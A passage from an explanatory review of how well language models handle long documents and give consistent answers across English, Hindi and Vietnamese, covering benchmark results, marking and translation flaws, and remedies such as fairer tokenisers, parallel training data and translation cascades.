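The standard error for an accuracy of 30% on 50 questions is about 6.5 points, so two languages could differ by up to 18 points by chance. Some swings are too large to be explained by chance. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy at counting in Vietnamese rose from 34% at 32,000 tokens to 68% at 64,000, then fell to 14% at 128,000. The model may have been guessing, and the number it guessed most often may have changed with the length of the text.

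In English, Hindi and Vietnamese alike, accuracy on the longest texts was lower by a little over a fifth of its 4,000-token level. Averaged over four kinds of prompt, English fell from 56.2% at 4,000 tokens to 43.1% at 32,000 and above, Hindi from 45.5% to 35.5%, and Vietnamese from 41.0% to 32.2%. In ONERULER, by contrast, the gap between languages widened with length. The size of the drop is uncertain, because other averages in the paper imply scores about four points lower for the longest texts.

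Using equal token counts may have helped Hindi here, since Llama 3's tokeniser needs about 2.6 times as many tokens for Hindi as for the same content in English. If the texts had equal content instead, accuracy in Hindi might have fallen further.

### Errors in translation and marking

A preprint of the MLRBench study (Hengle, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) includes the football story in all seven languages. The Spanish version turns "Daniel picked up the football there" into *Santiago aprendió a jugar al fútbol allí*, "Santiago learned to play football there". In the Vietnamese version, the first character picks up and leaves *bóng đá*, the sport, and another later grabs *quả bóng*, "the ball". A careful reader might not realise that both terms refer to the same object.

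The team checked a random 5% of the translations by hand and found none misleading. They also translated the texts back into English and found the results very similar to the originals, but a high average similarity score doesn't rule out a wrong verb in an individual text.

Marking could be a bigger problem. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected word in any of the seven languages. In one Hindi example, the story uses *rasoī* ("kitchen") but the answer key has *rasoīghar*, a longer word for the same room. A model that copies the word from the story would get no marks unless the program also accepts synonyms. The Chinese football story also uses a different word for "hallway" from the one in its answer key.

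This may explain why Hindi accuracy was so low on the easiest task. At 16,000 tokens, it was 32 points below English at finding one fact but only 6 points below on yes-or-no questions, which also depend on a single sentence. Correcting for guessing on the yes-or-no questions widens that gap only to about 12 points. The step-by-step prompt, which also told the model to translate the text into English, raised accuracy at finding one fact from 37% to 56% in Hindi but only from 69% to 76% in English. Translation may have helped because an English answer such as *kitchen* would match the key, but the reasoning steps could also have helped.

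The results also depend on the model. Using the step-by-step prompt, Hengle and colleagues compared Llama with two other small models in English, Chinese and Hindi. At 128,000 tokens, Llama scored 35.3% in English and 26.8% in Chinese. Qwen2 7B scored 36.4% in English and 49.0% in Chinese, so Llama's low average in Chinese, its lowest across the seven languages, can't be a general effect of Chinese on long-context reasoning. The team left out commercial models because prompts this long would have cost too much.

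### Real documents in English and Arabic

Questions about real documents are closer to what people ask chatbots. *LC-Eval* (Jubair, Omayrah and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,903 items in English and Arabic, drawn from news, encyclopaedia articles, guides and books. The texts range from about 4,000 to more than 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers, and at least two of three human annotators had to approve each item.

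The table shows four of the scores for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The first score measures how many of the reference answer's facts also appear in the model's answer.

| Task | GPT-4o, Arabic | GPT-4o, English | Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | Llama 3.1 8B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from several documents | 70.6% | 77.8% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| Identify the source documents | 72.3% | 40.5% | 16.0% | 41.5% |
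| Judge whether a claim is true | 68.0% | 81.4% | 52.1% | 56.1% |
| Multiple choice | 79.4% | 87.4% | 49.6% | 81.3% |

Jubair and colleagues conclude that all the models did better in English, and most scores support this. But GPT-4o identified its sources much better in Arabic than in English. This matters because a correct answer with the wrong source is hard to verify.

In another task, either the question was in Arabic and the document in English, or the reverse. The harder direction depends on the model. GPT-4o's answers contained 73.5% of the expected facts when the question was in Arabic and 78.8% when it was in English. Qwen2.5 72B did better with Arabic questions (77.6% against 68.8%).

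The Arabic and English documents are different texts, so one set may be harder. A model may also have learned more about the English texts in training, since many of the English books come from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old and well-known works. GPT-4o still averaged 56% without the document, compared with 76% with it, and the document helped more in Arabic.

Some very low scores probably reflect a failure to answer in the expected form rather than poor comprehension. The small model Phi-3.5-mini got 78.8% of the English multiple-choice questions right but only 3.6% of the Arabic ones. Random guessing among four options would get about 25%, so the model must often have given no valid answer.

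LC-Eval sorts texts by number of words, but Arabic and English texts with the same word count can differ in how many tokens they use and how much content they hold. GPT-4o's tokeniser uses about 2.0 tokens per Arabic word and 1.3 per English word. Arabic also attaches "and" and "the" to the following word, so 10,000 Arabic words usually hold more content than 10,000 English ones.

### Summaries, conversations and long tasks

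*MGAL* comes closer to testing equal content across languages, because its United Nations reports have matching sentences in the same positions in all six languages. The twelve models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged about 73% on questions with short answers. Their summaries averaged 19 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written one. GPT-5 scored 15.5 and GLM-4.5 scored 26.9, even though GPT-5 was the best at questions about a single paragraph. A good summary in different words gets a low score, so these scores are weak evidence of whether the summaries were accurate.

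The models' paragraphs and summaries were often well written but departed from the source. For example, a model might state that a policy was already in force when the report only recommended it. Someone who asks for a summary because the report is too long to read is unlikely to notice the error.

None of *MGAL*, LC-Eval, ONERULER and MLRBench tests whether a model can answer questions about a long document originally written in Hindi or Vietnamese, such as an Indian court judgment or a Vietnamese government report. *MGAL* and LC-Eval don't cover either language. ONERULER includes a book in each, but only as text in which to hide numbers and words, and MLRBench uses translations of short English stories.

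Short tests can't measure how well a model handles long documents in languages other than English. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages that went through a separate stage of training on long texts. Its average on Indian-language benchmarks was 46.6% before that stage and 46.8% after it. The benchmarks consist mostly of short exam questions, so the scores could have stayed level even if the model had become much better at reading long Hindi documents.

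Some demanding tests cover only one or two languages. LOONG has 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, all in English or Chinese, according to *You don't need long context* (2026). LongBench v2 includes 39 questions about long dialogues, but *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (2026) notes that all the benchmark's examples are in English. A long Vietnamese conversation would test whether a model can keep track of which kinship terms the speakers use for "I" and "you", which an English conversation can't test.

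MLRBench, LC-Eval and *MGAL* test single responses to a fixed text, so they don't measure the reliability of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps. An agent has to keep reading its own notes and earlier results, so small differences in reliability between languages can build up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 98% in Hindi, and one error ruins the task, it will complete a 50-step task 61% of the time in English and 36% in Hindi.

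The models in these studies are also old. Those in *MGAL* date from 2025, and most of those in MLRBench and LC-Eval from 2024. Developers often report newer models' scores on MRCR and GraphWalks, two long-context tests that OpenAI released in 2025. In MRCR, a model must find one of several similar replies in a long English conversation. GraphWalks fills the context window with links between random strings of characters, and the model must trace those links. A high score on either test is weak evidence of how well a model reads a long Hindi report.

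### A test for English, Hindi and Vietnamese

A better test could start with 60 documents of about 9,000 words each, such as court judgments and company reports. Twenty would be written in English, 20 in Hindi and 20 in Vietnamese, and professional translators would translate each into the other two languages. If a model did worse in Hindi even on documents originally in Hindi, clumsy translation couldn't be the reason. The documents should be recent and little known, and researchers should also ask each question without any document to see how often the model can still answer correctly.

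Each long text would combine several documents on related subjects, including those that contain the answer. The next table assumes a tokeniser with a premium of 1.6 for Hindi and 1.5 for Vietnamese.

| Text | English | Hindi | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three documents | 36,000 tokens | 57,600 tokens | 54,000 tokens |
| Five documents | 60,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 90,000 tokens |

Each row compares the languages with equal content. Comparing five English documents with three Hindi or Vietnamese ones gives roughly equal tokens. As in MLNeedle, a third version would contain only the passages needed to answer the question. *100-LongBench* (2025) argues that most benchmarks fail to separate long-context performance from a model's basic ability. A simple way to do so is:

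share of accuracy kept = accuracy with the long text / accuracy with only the needed passages

If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 81% in English and from 70% to 63% in Hindi as texts get longer, it keeps 90% of its short-text accuracy in both languages. Its problem with Hindi is therefore not specific to long texts.

Ten questions per document would give 600 in total. A third would ask for a single fact, a third would require passages from two documents, and a third would have no answer in the text. Because the questions are the same in every language, researchers can compare results question by question. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% threshold, they need roughly:

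number of questions = 7.84 × (*s* − *d*²) / *d*²

Here *s* is the share of questions that the model gets right in one language but not the other. If *s* is 15%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 460 questions. The other 140 are included because questions about the same document are not fully independent. With only the 200 questions of one type, the smallest detectable difference is about 7.5 points.

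Each question should be asked three times, with the documents in a different order each time, and the three results averaged rather than counted as separate questions. The long texts would total about 700 million input tokens per model, or roughly $1,800 at GPT-4o's price. Translating about a million words would probably cost much more.

Native speakers should list the acceptable answers to each question, including different word forms and synonyms, and check a sample of any automatic marking. For summaries, they could list ten facts that a good summary needs, then count how many of them the model's summary includes and how many of its statements the documents don't support. They could also write a smaller set of long conversations to test whether a model remembers earlier requests.

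The pattern of results would suggest which cause to investigate.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Hindi keeps less of its accuracy than English with the same documents, but about as much when the token counts match | Tokenisation |
| Hindi is behind even with only the needed passages, and further training on Hindi text narrows the gap without a change of tokeniser | Training data |
| Hindi accuracy falls when the question and the document use different forms of the same word, and English accuracy falls much less | Morphology |

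To test the effect of morphology, researchers could write two versions of some questions. If a Hindi document has *laṛkõ* ("boys", in the oblique case), one version would use the same form and the other would use *laṛkā* ("boy"). The English versions would use *boys* and *boy*. Vietnamese has no such endings, so if rewording the Vietnamese questions lowered accuracy by a similar amount, that would suggest the model has trouble with rewording in general.

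## What makes models more reliable across languages?

Developers can change the tokeniser, the training text or the later training, and users can change how they ask. Most of these remedies improve only one thing. A fairer tokeniser evens out token counts across languages but barely changes test scores. Translated training text makes a model a much better translator but only slightly better at other tasks. Translating questions into English raises scores on some tests and lowers them on others. Few studies check whether these remedies make a model's answers more consistent across languages.

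The table compares the five remedies with the most detailed results.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Agreement between languages | Tokens needed | Results for Hindi or Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser that favours the worst-off language | no clear change | not measured | more even | both |
| New tokens for one language | small gain | not measured | not reported | neither |
| Translations side by side in training | large gain in translation, little elsewhere | not measured | no change | Vietnamese |
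| Training on one question in several languages at once | gain, mostly on one narrow task | not measured | no change | Vietnamese |
| Translating into English and back | mixed | not measured | more | both |

### A tokeniser that helps the worst-off language first

Ordinary byte-pair encoding always joins the most frequent pair, which favours the language with the most text. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, changed that rule. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

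1. Split a small set of parallel sentences with the current tokeniser and count the tokens in each language.
2. Pick the language that needs the most tokens.
3. Find the most frequent pair in that language's part of the training text and make it a new token.
4. Apply the new join to every language.

This example again uses the sentence about the boy and the bread, as the only text in each language. As before, pairs count only inside words.

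| Join | Language picked | New token | English | Hindi | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 17 | 45 | 28 |
| 1 | Hindi | first two bytes of ten of the signs | 17 | 35 | 28 |
| 2 | Hindi | first two bytes of the other four signs | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| 3 | Hindi | the whole vowel sign *e* | 17 | 29 | 28 |

If the training text contained the English sentence a hundred times, ordinary byte-pair encoding would make its first joins in English. The parity-aware version would still make the same three choices. It makes its first English join only when Hindi and Vietnamese are both down to about 17 tokens.

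The rule can get stuck on one language. Because no join crosses the spaces between syllables, Vietnamese could run out of possible joins while it still needs more tokens than English, and the algorithm would keep picking it with no joins left to make. One variant therefore limits how often the algorithm can pick each language. With 30 languages, it skips any language that it has picked seven times in the last 100 picks. A hybrid variant uses the ordinary method for the first half of the joins and the new rule for the second half.

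In a test with 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the new rule cut the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality in token counts across languages, from 0.064 to 0.007. With the hybrid, it was 0.015. The average sentence took about 36 tokens with or without the new rule, so increases in some languages offset the reductions in others.

To check whether the hybrid tokeniser harmed performance, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and tested them in 22 languages. With the hybrid tokeniser, average accuracy rose in 14 languages, fell in six and stayed the same in two. Accuracy in Hindi was 33.9% with both tokenisers, and in Vietnamese it rose from 33.7% to 33.9%. Nearly all the differences are within the margin of error. But guessing would score about 31% in Hindi and 30% in Vietnamese, so these models may be too weak to show a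 real benefit or harm. Foroutan and colleagues did not train models with the version that made the 89% cut.

The method therefore makes costs fairer, but there is no evidence so far that it improves answers. It adds little work when a developer builds a new tokeniser and no extra computation when the model runs. It helps existing models only if developers retrain them, because a model's parameters are trained for one vocabulary.

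### Adding tokens, or doing without them

Developers who want to keep an existing model can add tokens for a language that its vocabulary covers badly. The model has to learn an embedding, its list of numbers, for each new token, and a random starting point wastes training. Zheng (2026), in *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages*, starts each one from related English tokens instead:

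new embedding = Σ (weight of English token × its embedding) / Σ weights

A bilingual dictionary helps to find English tokens similar in meaning to a new token, and the closest get the largest weights in its starting embedding. If a developer added *roṭī* this way, the word's embedding might start close to that of *bread*. The model then continues training on text in the new language.

Zheng tried this on multilingual BERT, a fill-in-the-blank model from 2018, with seven languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Sinhala. Scores were 0.54% higher than with a random start for labelling parts of speech and 2.60% higher for finding names. Both versions had the new tokens, so these figures measure the benefit of the better starting point, not of the tokens themselves.

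Byte-level models such as Google's ByT5 have no learned vocabulary and read the 256 possible bytes directly. This prevents odd splits but keeps the byte premium. The model takes 2.6 times as many steps to read the Hindi sentence above as the English one. With GPT-4o's tokeniser the ratio is only about 1.6, so a plain byte-level model would put Hindi speakers at a greater disadvantage relative to English speakers. The English sentence also gets longer, from about four tokens to 17 bytes.

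Newer byte-level models shorten the sequence by grouping bytes according to how predictable the next byte is. A group could hold a whole Hindi word, which would remove much of the extra sequence length. But Foroutan and colleagues say nobody has studied how evenly such models treat different languages.

### Does translated text help in training?

Developers often add parallel text to the training data in the hope that it will link the languages inside the model. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) found little benefit. But *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and *OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) found large gains, mainly in translation.

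| | Leino and Tiedemann | Huang and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | English and Finnish | English with French or Swahili | English with ten others, including Vietnamese |
| Starting point | new models, 1.4 billion parameters | new models, 1.3 billion parameters | OLMo 2, an existing English model, 7 billion parameters |
| Text in translated pairs | 0 to 5% | all of it, then none in a short last stage | about 75% |
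| Compared with | less or no paired text | the same documents, not side by side | ordinary text in the ten languages |
| What they measured | similarity inside the model | translation and other tests | translation and other tests |

Leino and Tiedemann trained four models on 200 billion tokens each, with translated sentence pairs making up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. They then compared the models' internal representations of English sentences and their Finnish translations. One measure of similarity peaked at about 0.7 in the middle layers of all four models. In each model, about 51,000 of the 132,000 neurons hardly distinguished the two languages. The pairs may have helped the representations become similar sooner, but the model trained without pairs caught up.

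For all four models, 5% of the text came from the same translated collections, which kept the subject matter equal. In the model with no pairs, the sentences appeared without their translations beside them. The experiment therefore tested the effect of pairing, which a model may not need in order to connect two languages. It didn't test whether any of the models answered Finnish questions better.

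Huang and colleagues trained models on whole web documents, each placed next to its machine translation, and then on separate documents. After 100 billion tokens of paired documents and 20 billion of separate ones, the English–French model scored 34.0 on BLEU, the word-matching translation score, compared with 19.3 after ordinary training of the same length. The English–Swahili score rose from 9.1 to 13.2. On tests of language understanding, the English–French score barely changed (47.7% to 47.8%). In the English–Swahili model, the Swahili average rose by 2 points and the English average fell by about half a point.

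Pairing documents with their translations throughout training gave no lasting advantage in understanding. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way comes to rely on a translation, which an ordinary question doesn't provide. Returning to separate documents trains it to work without one.

Part of the gain may come from restarting the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. The last stage restarted it and then lowered it gradually, while the ordinary models kept their original schedule. Reversing the two stages also raised English–French BLEU at every length tested, as one would expect if the restart helped by itself. Training a model with the same restart but only on separate documents would show how much of the gain comes from the restart.

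Nguyen and colleagues trained OLMo 2 further on 34.7 billion tokens. About 26 billion came from sentence pairs and the rest from English text, which was included so that the model would not lose its English. The training took 180 hours on eight graphics processors and cost under $12,000. The table compares the resulting model, OpenSeal, with OLMo 2 after further training on ordinary text in the ten languages.

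| Test | Ordinary text | Translated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU from English, ten languages | 24.2 | 31.1 |
| BLEU into English, ten languages | 30.2 | 38.0 |
| BLEU from English into Vietnamese | 35.3 | 43.4 |
| BLEU from Vietnamese into English | 34.4 | 41.0 |
| Vietnamese, whether one sentence follows from another | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Vietnamese, cause and effect | 72.8% | 73.8% |

Translation improved because the texts were paired. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the non-English half of each pair with unrelated text, the BLEU score for translation from English fell from 31.1 to 22.0. Outside translation, the clearest gain was on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. The average score for English and Chinese rose from 60.1% to 64.7%.

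The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Side-by-side translations teach a model to translate but change most other scores little. Leino and Tiedemann used few translation pairs and did not score translation, so they would have missed the main benefit. Sedova and colleagues put dictionary translations inside English text and also found only small gains on reasoning and knowledge tests.

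The best order remains unclear. In a smaller trial by Nguyen and colleagues, training on pairs and then ordinary text gave worse translation than the reverse, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found. That trial used equal amounts of each in training. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, ordinary text made up only a sixth of the training, so the model had less time to lose what it had learned from the pairs.

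### Better text in ten Indian languages

The most direct remedy is to train models on more and better text in the language. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages: Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Telugu, Tamil, Punjabi, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam and Urdu. The company says its models improved but gives no figures.

Its published exam scores can't show whether the programme improved performance in Hindi, because the 2025 and 2026 lists use different translations of the exam. Scores also rose sharply in Yoruba, which is not in the programme, and whatever raised them may have raised the Hindi scores too.

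Anthropic is also working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of local tasks in fields such as farming and law, and plans to publish them. A question about crop insurance in Maharashtra could reveal weaknesses that a translated American exam would not.

### Training a model to give the same answer

After the main training, developers can reward a model for giving similar answers in different languages. Agarwal, Meghwani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning LLMs for Multilingual Consistency in Enterprise Applications* by changing only which examples they grouped together in training.

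The model receives a question and ten passages. It has to reply "Yes, answer is present" if one of the passages answers the question, and "I don't know" if none does. Human translators translated the material into Arabic, Spanish, French, Japanese, Portuguese and Chinese. Ordinary fine-tuning mixes topics and languages at random in each small batch of examples. Here, a batch contains the same question and passages in the original language and all six translations, so each update to the model draws on all seven versions.

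Before any of this training, accuracy was up to 29 percentage points lower outside English than in English. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 73.6% in English and averaged 44.9% in the other languages. The table shows average accuracy outside English for three of the eight models.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Same question in one batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
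| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9% | 50.5% | 72.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 66.3% | 69.8% | 74.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gain, at 23.9 points. The six models outside the Llama 3.1 family gained 4.6 to 6.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning.

Much of the original drop probably reflects the form of the replies. Half the questions have an answer in the passages, so a model that always said "I don't know" would score 50%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.8% in French. Misunderstanding alone is unlikely to explain such a low score. The model may often have replied in French, which the marking would reject. The training would still help a company whose software expects an exact phrase, but 29 points probably overstates the gap in comprehension.

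There is also reason to doubt the claim that English doesn't suffer. Each of the eight models has exactly the same reported English score after ordinary and batch-wise training, and the same is true with a second training method. Sixteen exact matches between separately trained models would be very unlikely, so the tables may repeat one set of English results.

Vietnamese was not in the training batches but was one of four extra test languages. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 39.1% for Llama 3.1 70B and by about 2 points for two other models, compared with no training. There is no separate result for Hindi. The method needs translated examples, but machine translations worked nearly as well as human ones. It does not slow the finished model.

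Accuracy alone does not show how consistently a model answers across languages, though Agarwal and colleagues consider it enough for this task. After the training, Llama 3.1 8B was right 68.2% of the time in English and 65.5% in Arabic. Since each question had two possible answers, the model could have given the same answer in both languages on anywhere from 34% to 97% of the questions.

Other methods aim more directly at agreement across languages. In *Question Translation Training for Better Multilingual Reasoning* (2024), a model that first learned to translate questions into English usually answered maths problems more consistently, and it improved most clearly in languages such as Bengali, Thai and Swahili. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) adds a penalty for inconsistent responses to training. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* adds a similar penalty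 to safety training, so developers need fewer examples of refusals in each language.

Training a model to give consistent answers across languages can spread mistakes. If the English answer is wrong and the Hindi one is right, a model that learns to match English gets worse in Hindi while its agreement score rises. *CM-Align* (2025) addresses this by comparing several English answers and choosing a reliable one as the reference.

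### Translating into English and back

Users can't retrain a model, but they or an app's developers can translate a question into English, let the model work in English, and translate the answer back, a method called a translation cascade. In *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context*, Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared this method with answering directly in the user's language, on ten tests covering 285 languages. They tested GPT-4o-mini and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and each model did its own translating.

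Translation can lose the sense of a word, a local custom or the point of the question. In one Malay example, the question was what people usually eat first when they break the Ramadan fast. The English answer was "Dates", which was translated back into Malay as *tarikh*, a calendar date. When asked in Portuguese about *chanfana*, a goat dish from Portugal, the model reasoned in English about a lamb dish from Spain. Translation into English also loses a Hindi speaker's choice of "you" and the hint of age in a Vietnamese speaker's word for "I", and translating the answer back can't recover either.

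Mazumder and colleagues' remedy is to give the last step the original question and the English reasoning, along with the answer. When given the Malay question, the model wrote *kurma*, the fruit. The table shows average accuracy on three tests.

| Test and model | Direct answer | Plain cascade | Cascade that keeps the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam (Global-MMLU), Llama 3.1 8B | 36.1% | 40.8% | 43.1% |
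| Exam (Global-MMLU), GPT-4o-mini | 61.9% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Reading (Belebele), Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 56.9% | 58.2% |
| Reading (Belebele), GPT-4o-mini | 71.4% | 53.5% | 58.2% |
| Maths (MGSM), Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 40.2% | 49.6% |
| Maths (MGSM), GPT-4o-mini | 86.4% | 92.4% | 91.5% |

Across all ten tests and three models, the plain cascade beat direct answers in 16 of 30 comparisons, just over half. The version that kept the original question beat them in 21. Compared with the plain cascade, this version was significantly better in 18 comparisons and worse in two. It helped most with open-ended questions, and most of the gain came from including the original question. However, its instructions for non-maths questions also told the model to answer in the cultural context of the language, which the plain cascade's did not, so the wording could account for part of the gain.

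Llama scored 36% on the exam in Hindi both directly and with the plain cascade, and 40% when the last step kept the question. In Vietnamese, the scores were 39%, 36% and 40%. These differences are too small to mean much, because every score is a whole number, which suggests only 100 questions per language. The English score fell more, from 62% directly to 52% with the plain cascade, although the questions were already in English. The extra steps can therefore lower scores, and any benefit from working in English has to outweigh that loss.

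Poor translation explains some of the failures. An automatic judge found that GPT-4o-mini had translated 65% of the questions faithfully, compared with 40% for Llama and 27% for Mistral. Many errors were lapses such as leaving text untranslated or answering the question instead of translating it. Stronger models should make fewer of them, but they have less to gain from a cascade. Claude Fable 5.2 already reaches 99.4% of its English score in Hindi, so on that kind of exam a perfect cascade could add only about half a point, and it would take three requests instead of one.

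A lighter method translates only the name that the question is about. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds the English name to prompts in other languages, either beside the original name or in its place. This substantially raised both accuracy and agreement across languages. Someone asking in Hindi about a small monastery could write its name in Latin letters as well as Devanagari, which adds only a few tokens and leaves the rest of the question unchanged.

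### Asking in several languages and naming the reply language

Another option is to ask the same question in English, Hindi and Vietnamese and take the majority answer. If the model is right 80% of the time in each language and its errors are independent, at least two of the three answers will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If it makes the same mistakes in every language, the majority answer will still be right only 80% of the time.

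The second case may be closer to the truth for many questions. Mishra and colleagues found that one model's answers in two languages were more alike than two models' answers in one language, so asking a different model in Hindi may catch more errors than asking the same model in English. A vote would make answers more consistent, because everyone would get the result of the same three questions whichever language they started from. It would also cost at least three times as much as asking once, so a fair test would compare it with asking three times in English.

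Naming the reply language in a prompt takes almost no effort and mainly prevents replies that the reader can't follow, like the answer to a Telugu question that switched to English halfway through. Mazumder and colleagues always named the language in their prompts for direct answers, so their results don't show whether doing so improves accuracy. For Hindi, naming the script also helps, because "Reply in Hindi" doesn't specify Devanagari or Latin letters, and some readers are comfortable with only one of them.
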